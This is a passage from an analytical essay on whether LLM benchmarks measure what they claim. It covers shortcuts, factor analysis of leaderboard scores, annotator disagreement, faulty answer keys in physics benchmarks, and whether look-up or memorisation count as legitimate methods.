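To apply this, a designer can run the items under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, discard the outputs that fail the checks, and calculate how often the rest are correct. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 problems, and its other 80 outputs pass the checks, with 76 correct. Its ordinary score is 76%, but it solves 95% of the problems it attempts. The second figure is better evidence of what the model can do. A school that wants a maths tutor also needs the first figure, because its pupils will get the refusals too.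 If the model had attempted only five problems, getting all five right would be weak evidence of its ability.

One model may respond badly to a prompt that suits another, so a fair comparison of capabilities would use the best prompt for each. HELM gives every model the same prompts, partly because its designers regard prompting as something users do. This is the better method for finding out what people will get if they all write the same prompt, while searching for each model's best prompt is better for measuring what the model is capable of, as long as the designer rules out prompts that give away the answer.

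The distinction between trying and succeeding also helps explain what safety training does. A model trained not to write hate speech will usually refuse, but a cleverly worded prompt can often still get it to comply. The training has made the model less likely to try but left the capability mostly intact. If no prompt could get around the training, most people would say the model had lost the capability. This case is a problem for the conditional analysis, because it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

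On this account, a model that has had further training is a new model. Zhang and colleagues ranked models after training each one on the benchmark's own material, so their rankings are only indirect evidence of what the original models could do. The less training a model needs before it succeeds, the stronger that evidence is.

The main practical difficulty is knowing which changes to a problem matter. When researchers repeated the GSM-Symbolic experiment, most of the supposedly irrelevant clauses failed the researchers' check for irrelevance. In translation, almost any change to the input should change the output. No check of this kind can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. Still, before crediting a model with a capability, designers should name the most likely alternative explanation of its success and find items on which the two explanations predict different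 answers.

### Two ways to draw up the list

Subramonian and colleagues distinguish between practitioners who start with an application and those who start with an ability, and the two methods go wrong in different ways.

A designer who starts from the maths tutor might watch some lessons and conclude that the model has to understand badly spelled questions, solve the problems, work out where a pupil went wrong, explain the mistake at the right level and avoid giving away the answer. Items taken from real lessons would involve all five capabilities. A high score would reassure the school, but nobody could tell from a low score what to fix, because any of the five could be missing.

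A designer who wants to measure multi-step reasoning needs a task that requires it, and might choose word problems like those in GSM8K. If models can get the answers another way, the benchmark may not measure reasoning at all, even though its score seems easy to interpret. It also won't be useful then to a school looking for a model to tutor students, because the designer never asked what a tutor has to do.

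Federiakin (2025) writes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that benchmark designers, unlike people who write tests for humans, mostly seem to assume that the items should represent every aspect of a skill. They therefore collect thousands of items, which is feasible because language models don't get tired, and chance has little effect on scores from such a long test. But mathematical reasoning, for example, can be used in endlessly many situations, and even a very large collection of items can't be shown to cover them all.

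Test developers in education and psychology have moved towards defining what should cause a correct answer and trying to eliminate other causes. If one person scores lower than another on a test of science literacy, the developers have to show that the difference comes from science literacy and not from mathematical ability, general intelligence or luck. This takes much more work per item but requires fewer items. It also forces the developers to define the ability they are testing. Federiakin points out that one researcher could define mathematical ability as adding and subtracting and another as multiplying and dividing, and their results might contradict each other.

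A designer can combine the approaches by starting from the application, choosing the capability that matters most, and writing items that a model is unlikely to get right by other means. Any list of the capabilities a task involves is a set of hypotheses about its items, and designers have often been wrong about these.

### Shortcuts

Models can do far better than guessing on some natural language inference datasets without comparing the two sentences, although the task is to judge whether one follows from the other. Several groups of researchers showed this in 2018 by training models on the second sentence alone. Crowdworkers had written each second sentence to fit an assigned label, and when they needed a contradiction they often used words like "nobody" or "not". A model could learn to associate those words with the answer "contradiction" and ignore the first sentence.

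In 2019 McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a test set aimed at a different shortcut. In the standard benchmarks, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. HANS contains pairs where it doesn't. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains all the words of "The judge thanked the lawyer", in the same order, but does not imply it. BERT, a Google language model that did well on the standard benchmarks, did much worse on pairs like this. McCoy and colleagues concluded that it had often used the shortcut to get correct answers on those benchmarks.

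Models that saw only half the input still succeeded, which shows that many items do not require the capability. A model that sees both sentences might compare them anyway, and HANS gives evidence about what a particular model relies on. A designer needs the half-input test before publishing a benchmark, and a user needs a test like HANS before trusting a model's score.

Newer benchmarks have similar faults. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 reports that models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the choices alone, because designers often make up the wrong choices and the right one stands out. To measure this, shash42 and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the choices without the questions. They also found that at least half of the questions in MMMU Pro, which is meant to require understanding both text and images, can be answered without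 the image.

A high score on an image benchmark may conceal mediocre use of images if some items can be answered from the text alone. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark where half the items don't need the picture. If it gets all of those right, they account for 50 of its 80 points. The other 30 come from the half that depends on the image, so it answers 60% of those items correctly. That rate could be higher if the model missed some of the items that don't need the picture, but we can't determine this from the overall score.

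shash42 argues that a shortcut matters even if current models don't use it, because developers will try to raise their scores once a benchmark becomes popular, and both they and their training methods tend to find the easiest way. Benchmark builders sometimes dispute this. The argument seems right for a benchmark meant to last several years, but it matters less for a single experiment on existing models.

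PostTrainBench, one of shash42's examples, is intended to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. An AI agent gets ten hours, one powerful graphics processor and web access to improve a small language model's score on a given test. Ten hours on one processor is too little for most advanced training methods. The best agents usually download worked solutions that a stronger model has produced and train the small model to imitate them. Much of the score therefore depends on finding the latest strong model whose solutions are available. Developers at the frontier can't rely on this skill, because they have no stronger model to copy.

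Designers can also change what a benchmark requires without meaning to. Many discard the questions that a leading model answers correctly, so that the benchmark looks hard. Suppose the model gets 70% of the questions right and the designer keeps the other 30%. The model now scores 0%. If its mistakes were random, a new model that is equally good would score about 70% on the remaining questions, which would look like a large improvement. Mistakes aren't wholly random in practice, so the effect will be smaller. Designers who filter questions this way should read the ones they kept and ask what makes them harder than the ones they discarded, since later gains will mostly reflect improvement at that.

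shash42 proposes that a benchmark's designer look for shortcuts in it before publishing. The designer first imagines training a model on many similar items until it scores 90%, and asks what the model would still be unable to do. They can then train a small model and read its outputs, or ask a coding agent to look for exploits. In one of shash42's current projects, asking OpenAI's Codex to find shortcuts led the team to redesign the evaluation. These tests can show that a task doesn't require a capability, but they can't prove that it does, because there may be a shortcut that nobody has found.

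### When the task needs something else as well

A task may require the intended capability and another one too. Questions about science often require a model both to know some facts and to reason from them. Suppose a benchmark is meant to test only the reasoning, and a model gets 63% of the questions right. Separate tests show that it knows the necessary facts for 70% of the questions, and it never succeeds without them. If r is its success rate when it knows the facts, then

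0.63 = 0.70 × r + 0.30 × 0

so r = 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90. The model reasons correctly nine times out of ten when it has something to reason about.

Another model might also score 63% by knowing the facts for 90% of the questions and reasoning correctly on 70% of those. The first model would benefit from a search engine, but the second would still make most of its mistakes even if it could look everything up.

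The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the questions have four choices and the first model guesses when it doesn't know the facts, it gets a quarter of that 30% right by luck, or 7.5 points. Then r = (0.63 − 0.075) / 0.70, which is about 0.79. The designer should also check whether questions that need obscure facts need harder reasoning, for example by putting the facts in the prompt. If the first model never guesses, its score should rise from 63% to about 90%. If it rises only to 75%, the model has solved only 12 of every 30 questions whose facts it lacked, so missing facts were not the only reason it failed them.

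Bean and colleagues advise designers to control for unrelated skills, but they can't say in general which skills are unrelated. Someone who thinks a good scientific reasoner has to know some science would report only the 63%.

### Inferring capabilities from scores

With scores for many models on many tests, researchers can look for capabilities in the pattern of the results. The usual method is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for studying human abilities. Its basic equation for a single unobserved ability is

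X = α + λξ + ε

X is a model's score on one test, and ξ is its level of the ability. The intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises when ξ rises by one unit, and ε is everything else that affects the score, including luck and the peculiarities of the test.

Suppose ξ is zero for an average model and each unit is one standard deviation. A test with α = 60 and λ = 10 gives an average model an expected score of 60, and a model one standard deviation above average an expected score of 70. If the above-average model scores 73, ε is 3.

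Nobody can observe ξ, so researchers infer the loadings from the correlations between tests. If every test is scaled to have a standard deviation of one and the ε terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and a third test with a loading of 0.1 should hardly correlate with either. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. If one ability isn't enough to reproduce them well, researchers add more terms like λξ, each with its own ability, or factor.

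Researchers must then decide how many factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a factor found in a table of random numbers of the same size. Different rules and datasets give different answers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises earlier studies of language models, including one that found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks and another that found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks.

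Factor analysis doesn't determine what a factor represents. A factor that raises scores on every reasoning test might be reasoning, or it might be the amount of computation used in training.

#### Nineteen tasks from one benchmark

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate capabilities from model size. He used the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of openly available models. The tasks are all multiple choice and include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects that people swap, and recognising a shape from the code that draws it.

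Scores on every pair of tasks were positively correlated. The correlations averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, the average fell to 0.48. The tasks therefore have something in common besides their relationship to model size.

An ordinary factor model with five factors produced one that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. It had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks and tended to be higher in larger models. Kearns suspected that it was mainly a stand-in for size. He made two changes. He let size influence the capabilities directly, and he transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve by which accuracy tends to rise from guessing towards 100% as models grow. The dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns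 describes them roughly as follows:

| Factor | Tasks with high loadings | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| First | Counting objects, reading simple tables, parsing dates and formulas | In fairly small models |
| Second | Logical deduction, sarcasm, judging causes | In larger models |
| Third | Following a sequence of events, tracking swapped objects | Mostly in the largest models |

Kearns concludes that the general factor in the ordinary model was an illusion produced by size. His own results don't support this very well. When he fitted a model with the transformed scores but without size, it gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So changing the shape of the curve was enough to split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. All three factors also still rise with size.

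Kearns also tested whether the capabilities in his model could predict results on a task he had left out. For each task, he used the weaker 80% of models to estimate how scores depended on the capabilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and his model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task, which involved following a sequence of events and which both methods predicted badly.

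The study is still useful to a designer because it shows how much the list of capabilities can depend on a technical choice. Analysing the raw percentages gives one dominant capability, while transforming them first gives two large ones and a smaller one. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few originals.

#### Twelve benchmarks and two tests

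Zhu's August 2026 study of newer models examines whether "economic" benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Economic benchmarks are meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks that require an agent to use tools over many steps. They are a good example of benchmarks designed by starting from an application, and companies use them to decide which models to buy.

The data come from a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The main analysis uses the 96 entries that had scores on all twelve. Some of these are the same model with a different setting for how much it reasons. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds before the analysis:

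| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variation | 74.5%, so supported |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%, so supported |
| Removing the effect of date weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, so narrowly not supported |
| The economic benchmarks have a factor of their own | Parallel analysis retains one | It retains only a general factor, so not supported |
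| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | The gain is clearly above zero, and most of the four benchmarks show it | Supported with the best-fitting methods |

Zhu used release date because developers no longer publish the size of most leading models. In the third result, the fall missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, but its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so we can conclude almost nothing from the miss.

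The last two results seem to conflict. In the structural test, Zhu removed the effect of release date and looked for a group of benchmarks that varied together, but found no second factor strong enough to keep. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation, while three factors explained 80.8%.

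Both results can be true because the tests set very different standards. Parallel analysis measures the strength of a factor by its eigenvalue, where 1 is the amount of variation in a single benchmark. With only 96 entries, random data could produce a second eigenvalue of 1.57, so a second factor had to exceed that to count, and the observed value was 0.91. A weaker pattern can still improve predictions. For example, if a model is slightly better at coding than its average suggests, its score on one coding benchmark will help predict its score on another, even if coding explains too little of the variation to count as a separate factor.

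The disagreement is weaker evidence about economic benchmarks than the study's title implies. The advantage of using several factors was, if anything, slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three remained among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would be a sharper test. The twelve benchmarks probably measure more than one thing, but neither test shows that economic work is one of them. The result also depends on the prediction method. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well.

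Zhu recommends that designers run both tests on a new benchmark. If it passes both, it adds a capability that the existing benchmarks don't cover. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares some finer structure with them. If it passes neither, it mostly measures how recent a model is. This is good advice for anyone who claims that a benchmark measures a new capability, and the scores needed for the tests are often already public. But, as Zhu recognises, a benchmark for something new could fail the predictive test because nothing else on the leaderboard resembles it. Its designer would then need evidence from outside the leaderboard.

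### Human tests and human capabilities

The equation for a factor also gives us a way to ask whether a test measures the same thing in two groups. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores and g is the group. If two pupils are equally good at maths but the one who speaks English at home tends to score higher, the test is not invariant. Researchers usually check this by estimating the loadings, intercepts and error terms for each group and comparing them. A weaker version requires only the loadings to match.

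Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers are not justified in assuming that a test measures the same thing in language models as in people. Developers report models' results on school and professional exams, and researchers have given models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires that psychologists calibrated on particular human populations. Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

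Their main example is a questionnaire that measures five personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Some items are reversed, so agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. If a model answers 4 to every item, the ordinary items count as 4 and the reversed ones as 2, which averages to 3 when there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that ignores the questions can appear to have a normal human personality. Comparing averages was not a serious test of whether the model has a personality, because almost any result would have fitted the claim that it does.

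The same problem can arise when comparing two models. MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that improves by ten percentage points in law gains about 176 correct answers, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 30. Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that extra training in law had raised a model's general intelligence, yet a reader could draw that conclusion from a simple average. They don't object to using such a benchmark to rank models, as long as nobody calls the result a measurement of intelligence.

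Freiesleben would start from a theory of human abilities so that words like "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning. He wants to borrow only the theory of how the abilities are related, not the human tests as they stand. He warns that established intelligence tests may be in the models' training data, in which case a high score could reflect memory.

Freiesleben agrees with Sühr and colleagues that anyone who claims to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart must show that their measurements fit what psychologists know about that trait. Sühr and colleagues would then look for new dimensions on which models vary, some of which might have no human equivalent, but Freiesleben would keep the human theory until the evidence requires a change.

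There is some evidence against the human theory. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac (2024) assigned leaderboard tasks to the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben uses, and could not get an acceptable fit for 591 models. They had to settle for a general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This is only one attempt, and they assigned the tasks from their descriptions, so the assignments may have been wrong. But it suggests that a designer shouldn't assume a model that is good at one kind of "reasoning" will be good at the others, as a person usually would be.

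For many benchmarks, designers can avoid the dispute. A designer who calls the capability "solving grade-school word problems" makes no claim about a human trait, so nobody needs to show that models and children solve the problems in the same way. The dispute arises when someone concludes that a model reasons like a twelve-year-old because it got a twelve-year-old's score.

### What would count as an answer

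Subramonian and colleagues would accept a benchmark designer clearly listing the capabilities a task involves, explaining why they chose them, and explaining how they differ from those in other benchmarks for the task. They reviewed benchmark papers and found that designers often leave this out. A good list lets readers who think of the task differently see that the benchmark isn't for them. But it isn't evidence that the benchmark's items require the listed capabilities, as the history of natural language inference shows.

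People who regard a benchmark as a measuring instrument also want evidence that scores fall when the task demands more of a listed capability, and stay the same when it demands more of something irrelevant. Factor analysis can help, but it is a poor substitute for changing the items, because larger or newer models tend to be better at everything.

A benchmark meant only to rank models may still need a list of the capabilities its task involves. The best model will probably come first whatever the task requires if any shortcut helps all models equally, but the ranking can be wrong if one developer has found a shortcut and another hasn't.

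The experiment that a causal account of validity suggests, in which a researcher varies the wording and the calculations separately, could show how much these differences matter for a particular benchmark. Suppose several dozen models of about the same age take a set of word problems, a version with harder wording and a version with more steps. Two of them might produce these invented scores:

| Model | Original problems | Harder wording | More steps |
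|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| B | 95% | 76% | 92% |

If many pairs of models showed this pattern, the single score would be combining two capabilities, and the designer should report them separately. If models whose scores dropped on one version nearly always dropped about as much on the other, one score would be enough for most purposes. If harder wording didn't change any model's score, the designer could rule out reading as a limit on performance on this task, at least up to the difficulty tested.

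The results would not settle whether reading is part of mathematical reasoning. A teacher who thinks that understanding the question is half of mathematics could reasonably conclude from the table that model B is bad at maths, while a colleague who disagrees could conclude that it is bad at English.

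## When correct answers and acceptable methods are disputed

Five annotators split three to two on MNLI's pair of questions about a woman's body. A model gets no credit for giving the minority's answer and full credit for giving the majority's, even if it gave the majority's answer only because all but one of the words in the second question also appear in the first.

Subramonian and colleagues want designers to ask how people might dispute the correct outputs, the methods that count as doing the task, and the methods that don't. The last two are separate questions because people can agree about one and not the other. Two maths teachers may both refuse to credit a pupil who copied from the back of the book, but disagree about whether to credit one who tried numbers until one fitted.

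### Scoring a model against the annotators

Three annotators labelled the MNLI pair "entailment", meaning that the second question follows from the first, and two labelled it "neutral", so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Many models also give each label a probability. One way to compare the two is to add up the absolute differences:

distance = |p(entailment) − 0.6| + |p(neutral) − 0.4|

A distance of 0 is a perfect match. Three invented models might do as follows:

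| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Agrees with the key? | Distance from the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | No | 0.4 |

Scoring by the answer key gives A and B the same result. It also ranks A above C, although C is closer to what the annotators thought.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar measure from 2025, soft accuracy, which rewards overlap between the model's distribution and the annotators'. If overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares for each label, A scores 0.6, B scores 1 and C scores 0.8.

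Five annotators are too few to make these numbers reliable. Suppose 60% of all suitable annotators would choose entailment and the rest neutral. A new panel of five would then have a majority for neutral about 32% of the time, which would change the answer key. Even if 90% would choose entailment, about 7% of panels would split three to two for entailment. The margin of error on a share of 60% is more than 40 percentage points with five annotators and about 10 with a hundred.

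It is also unclear whether B's probabilities predict a split among people or only reflect uncertainty about the answer. A designer who wants to know whether a model can predict disagreement should ask it to do that. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) presents a competition with two such tasks. In one, participants predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and in the other, they predict which label each annotator chose.

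The second task can give different results from the first. Suppose a system correctly predicts the three-to-two split on the MNLI item but assigns both neutral votes to people who voted for entailment. It is then right about only one of the five annotators, whereas a system that predicts entailment for everyone is right about three.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* objects that such measures test whether a model's probabilities match people's judgments, not whether the model makes good decisions. For example, if leaving an abusive comment up is three times as bad as removing a harmless one, a moderation program should remove any comment with more than a 25% chance of being abusive. Estimating 20% when the right figure is 30% then leads to the wrong decision, while estimating 30% when the right figure is 90% leads to the right one, despite the much larger error. Scoring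 against the annotators therefore suits a designer who wants to know how people will read a text. If somebody is going to act on the output, it makes more sense to score the resulting decisions and weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is.

### Is the disagreement noise?

Researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as a nuisance. Dawid and Skene published the classic remedy in 1979. Their method estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate how reliable each annotator is, then re-estimates the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, repeating until the estimates settle. This works well if every item has one true label and the annotators' mistakes are unrelated. But if a few annotators consistently hold that one question can't follow from another, the method will give their labels less weight, as if they had been careless.

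In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators of natural language inference disagree because they lack information. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, they showed that disagreements persist when annotators have more context. In 2020, Nie, Zhou and Bansal released ChaosNLI, which collects many people's labels for each inference item. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) credits them with the term "human judgement distribution" for the shares of people who choose each label.

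Training results also provide some evidence that the spread of labels carries information. In 2019 researchers collected full distributions of labels for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and found that models trained on these distributions performed better on unfamiliar data. This isn't conclusive, since making labels less certain can help training for other reasons.

By 2022 Barbara Plank was arguing that researchers should preserve the variation at every stage, from collecting data to evaluating models. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more cautious. It observes that most existing work treats variation as either signal or noise, and it assumes neither in advance. This is the better starting point for a benchmark designer. The research on inference shows that some disagreement remains when annotators have more information, but not how much of the disagreement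 in a new dataset is of that kind. Subramonian and colleagues cite an earlier argument that some variation between annotators is acceptable but some labels are bad.

Models don't seem to predict disagreement the way they solve problems with one answer. In the BoN Appetit team's entry to the 2025 competition, a language model writes several chains of reasoning, another model grades every step, and the system keeps the prediction whose steps score best. According to the paper, the method did not handle disagreement well. One possible reason is that the grading model is meant to identify the correct line of reasoning, and a disputed item may have more than one.

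### Keys that are simply wrong

Many errors in answer keys don't stem from differing conceptions of the task. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) lists several audits that found such errors. For MMLU-Redux, researchers relabelled questions from MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, were probably wrong. Models scored substantially higher on HLE-Verified, a later revision of that exam.

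Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 apparent model mistakes the physicists classified, 194 came from faults in the question or the answer key, 95 were right answers that the grading program rejected, and 19 were wrong answers to sound questions.

For the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors blamed the benchmark in 86 of 98 cases. We can't tell how many of the answers were wrong, because this category also includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions.

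After the audit, the score of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on these questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because there were fewer questions, not because the graders accepted more answers. The auditors had examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and they removed the faulty ones. The model averaged about 95.5 accepted answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards.

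Ansari and colleagues reply that in many of these cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the key was wrong. Those questions should not count as failures. But an audit that checks only answers marked wrong misses any faulty question where the model gave the same incorrect answer as the key.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, provides better evidence. The auditors checked every problem, whether or not the model had failed it, then repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or about 12 more accepted answers on almost the same number of problems.

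Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors in an answer key that experts had written for the benchmark. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, at first scored in the high eighties, according to Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists who organised the project. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes his account of how the team investigated the mistakes. Astra's responses continued to contradict the experts' answers, and the experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several of them. Astra's answer matched the corrected one each time, and its final score was 49 out of 50, so about five of the original answers must have been wrong.

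The experts found specific errors in their own work, which is much better evidence that they had been wrong than a change of mind alone, which could come from deferring to a confident model. The team had less reason to recheck answers on which Astra and the experts agreed, but this probably did little harm because the answers are long decimals or sequences of numbers that nobody could guess, and two independent calculations are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Leaving such answers unchecked would matter more in a multiple-choice test with four options. If the key is wrong, a model that picks one of the three wrong options at random will agree with it a third of the time.

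### Telling an error from a disagreement

A designer with thousands of items needs a way to choose which to examine. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) run each of six models 20 times on every item and rank the models from weakest to strongest on the benchmark. They flag an item if its results depart from that order by more than chance would explain.

A flag is a reason to check an item, but Hu and colleagues say it does not confirm a defect. On GSM8K, the method flagged 3.8% of the items with one family of models and 28.1% of the same items with a mixed group, so these figures can't both be the proportion of faulty items. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method flagged between 48% and 58% of the items, depending on the models.

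They also record how much a model's repeated answers vary, which could help a reviewer guess what is wrong. If strong models keep giving the same answer and it doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong. If their answers split between two possibilities, the question may be ambiguous. Neither pattern is proof, because models trained on similar text can misread a question in the same way.

Someone then has to examine the item. The following procedure would separate most errors from most disagreements:

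1. Give the item to at least two people who know the subject, without showing them the key or any model's answer. Ask them to write down their assumptions as well as their answers.
2. If they agree with each other but not with the key, work through the key's answer again.
3. If they disagree with each other, show each of them the other's reasoning. If one of them finds a mistake and withdraws, there was an error.
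4. If neither withdraws, write two versions of the question, each with one person's assumptions spelled out, and have both people answer both versions. If they now agree on each version, the original question was ambiguous, and the designer can choose a version.
5. If they still disagree, they probably have different conceptions of the task. The designer can accept both answers, score models against the distribution, or leave the item out and say so.

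The designer should also put a random sample of unflagged items through the procedure. Otherwise reviewers will mostly find the faults that lowered models' scores and miss the ones that raised them.

These cases show where different items would come out:

| Item | What a comparison of the answers reveals | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A PHYBench problem about a rope around three balls. The model answers P/(3√6) and the key has (√6/18)P | The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave no credit | Fix the grader |
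| Several TheoPhysEval problems | The experts found mistakes in their calculations and withdrew their answers | Correct the key |
| A problem in CritPt, another research physics benchmark, about the energy of a magnetic material | Two standard conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four | State the convention |
| The MNLI item about a woman's body | The answer depends partly on whether one question can follow from another | State the benchmark's view of questions, then ask the annotators again |

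The MNLI item might need a second round of labeling, with both sentences rewritten as statements: "A woman's body is her most personal property" and "A woman's body is sacred property." If everyone then agreed, the puzzle about questions had caused the split. If people still disagreed, the dispute would be about whether something very personal is therefore sacred, and no instruction about grammar would resolve that.

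Some items have several correct answers that differ only in their level of detail. Subramonian and colleagues note that the reference answers in question-answering benchmarks such as HotpotQA have an arbitrary level of precision. If the key gives a person's birthplace as Paris, it is unclear whether "France" should also be accepted. The designer can usually resolve this by stating in the question how precise the answer has to be.

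### The case for a single answer

Scoring against a single answer key takes little work, and different graders give the same response the same score. People also often need one answer. A tax office, for instance, can't accept a distribution of opinions about whether a form is correct.

A designer can settle on a single answer key by having annotators discuss each disputed item until they agree, or by asking a panel of experts to rule on it. Both methods are good at removing careless mistakes. But when the dispute is real, the score measures whether a model follows the decision. That may be what the designer wants, provided the decision is public and the model has access to it.

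Adjudication also hides the dispute from later users unless the designer publishes the original labels. We know about the split over the MNLI item because its individual labels are available. Publishing the labels costs almost nothing once the designer has paid for them, and it lets anyone who disagrees with the ruling rescore the models.

Reporting separate scores for settled and disputed items would also help. Suppose all five annotators agree on 700 of 1,000 items and split three to two on the other 300. A model that agrees with the majority on 95% of the settled items and 60% of the disputed ones scores 84.5% overall. On a three-to-two split, the annotators also agree with the majority 60% of the time, so the model does as well as a typical annotator on the disputed items. Those items account for 12 of its 15.5 missing points, so the total alone can make the model seem to have more room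 for improvement than it does.

The third way to get a single answer key is to choose only questions that have one answer. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for problems with a known solution that was easy to check but hard to guess. They also changed answers from formulas to numbers, so that they did not need another model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. For example, one contributor asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for the particle's mass and other quantities and asked for two numerical results.

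Despite this care, two prompts did not specify which convention to use, and the team discovered this only after the final runs. They changed the answer key to accept every convention the tested models had used. A future model that makes a different but equally reasonable choice could still lose the point.

Raju wrote that contributors of such items had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project just for the benchmark (reported in Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

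The larger drawback is that the benchmark covers only settled questions. Chandra and colleagues point out that theoretical physics reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. Some fields also provide fewer suitable problems. The collection has seven problems in quantum field theory, which lends itself to hard calculations, and two in particle physics.

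High scores on such problems may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the work. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using a type of setup that had succeeded with open conjectures in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of them, although GPT-5.6-Sol had scored 87.5% on the corrected CritPt problems. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes tests of whether AI can do AI research for mostly using narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Researchers often have to pursue a promising idea, abandon it and try something unconventional before anyone knows what success would look like.

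A single answer key can still be the right choice, and for arithmetic it is the only sensible one. But a designer who discards every item on which experts disagree should report how many there were and what they were about, because users may care most about those items.

### Which methods count

A model may get a right answer by looking it up, remembering it or using a statistical cue. Each of these is sometimes an acceptable way to do the task.

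#### Looking things up

A librarian who looks up an answer is doing the job, but a pupil who does so in a closed-book exam is cheating. Chandra and colleagues deal with this by running their benchmark under two sets of rules. In the "realistic" version, agents can search the web, as physicists who use them as research assistants would want. In the "isolated" version, they can run programs but not search. Chandra and colleagues recommend this version for developers who want to know how much physics a model knows by itself. The numbers of problems solved, out of 50, were as follows:

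| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each model took each version only once, so most of these differences could be luck. Search access did not always help. On a problem about four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper about five dimensions without adapting them. On another problem, Opus used starting data from a paper instead of the data the question specified. In the isolated version, Opus did not search and did not make this mistake.

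#### Remembering

Many of the problems require detailed formulas from the literature, most of which the team did not supply. Since the models did nearly as well without the web, Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Using memorised formulas seems legitimate, as it would be for a physicist.

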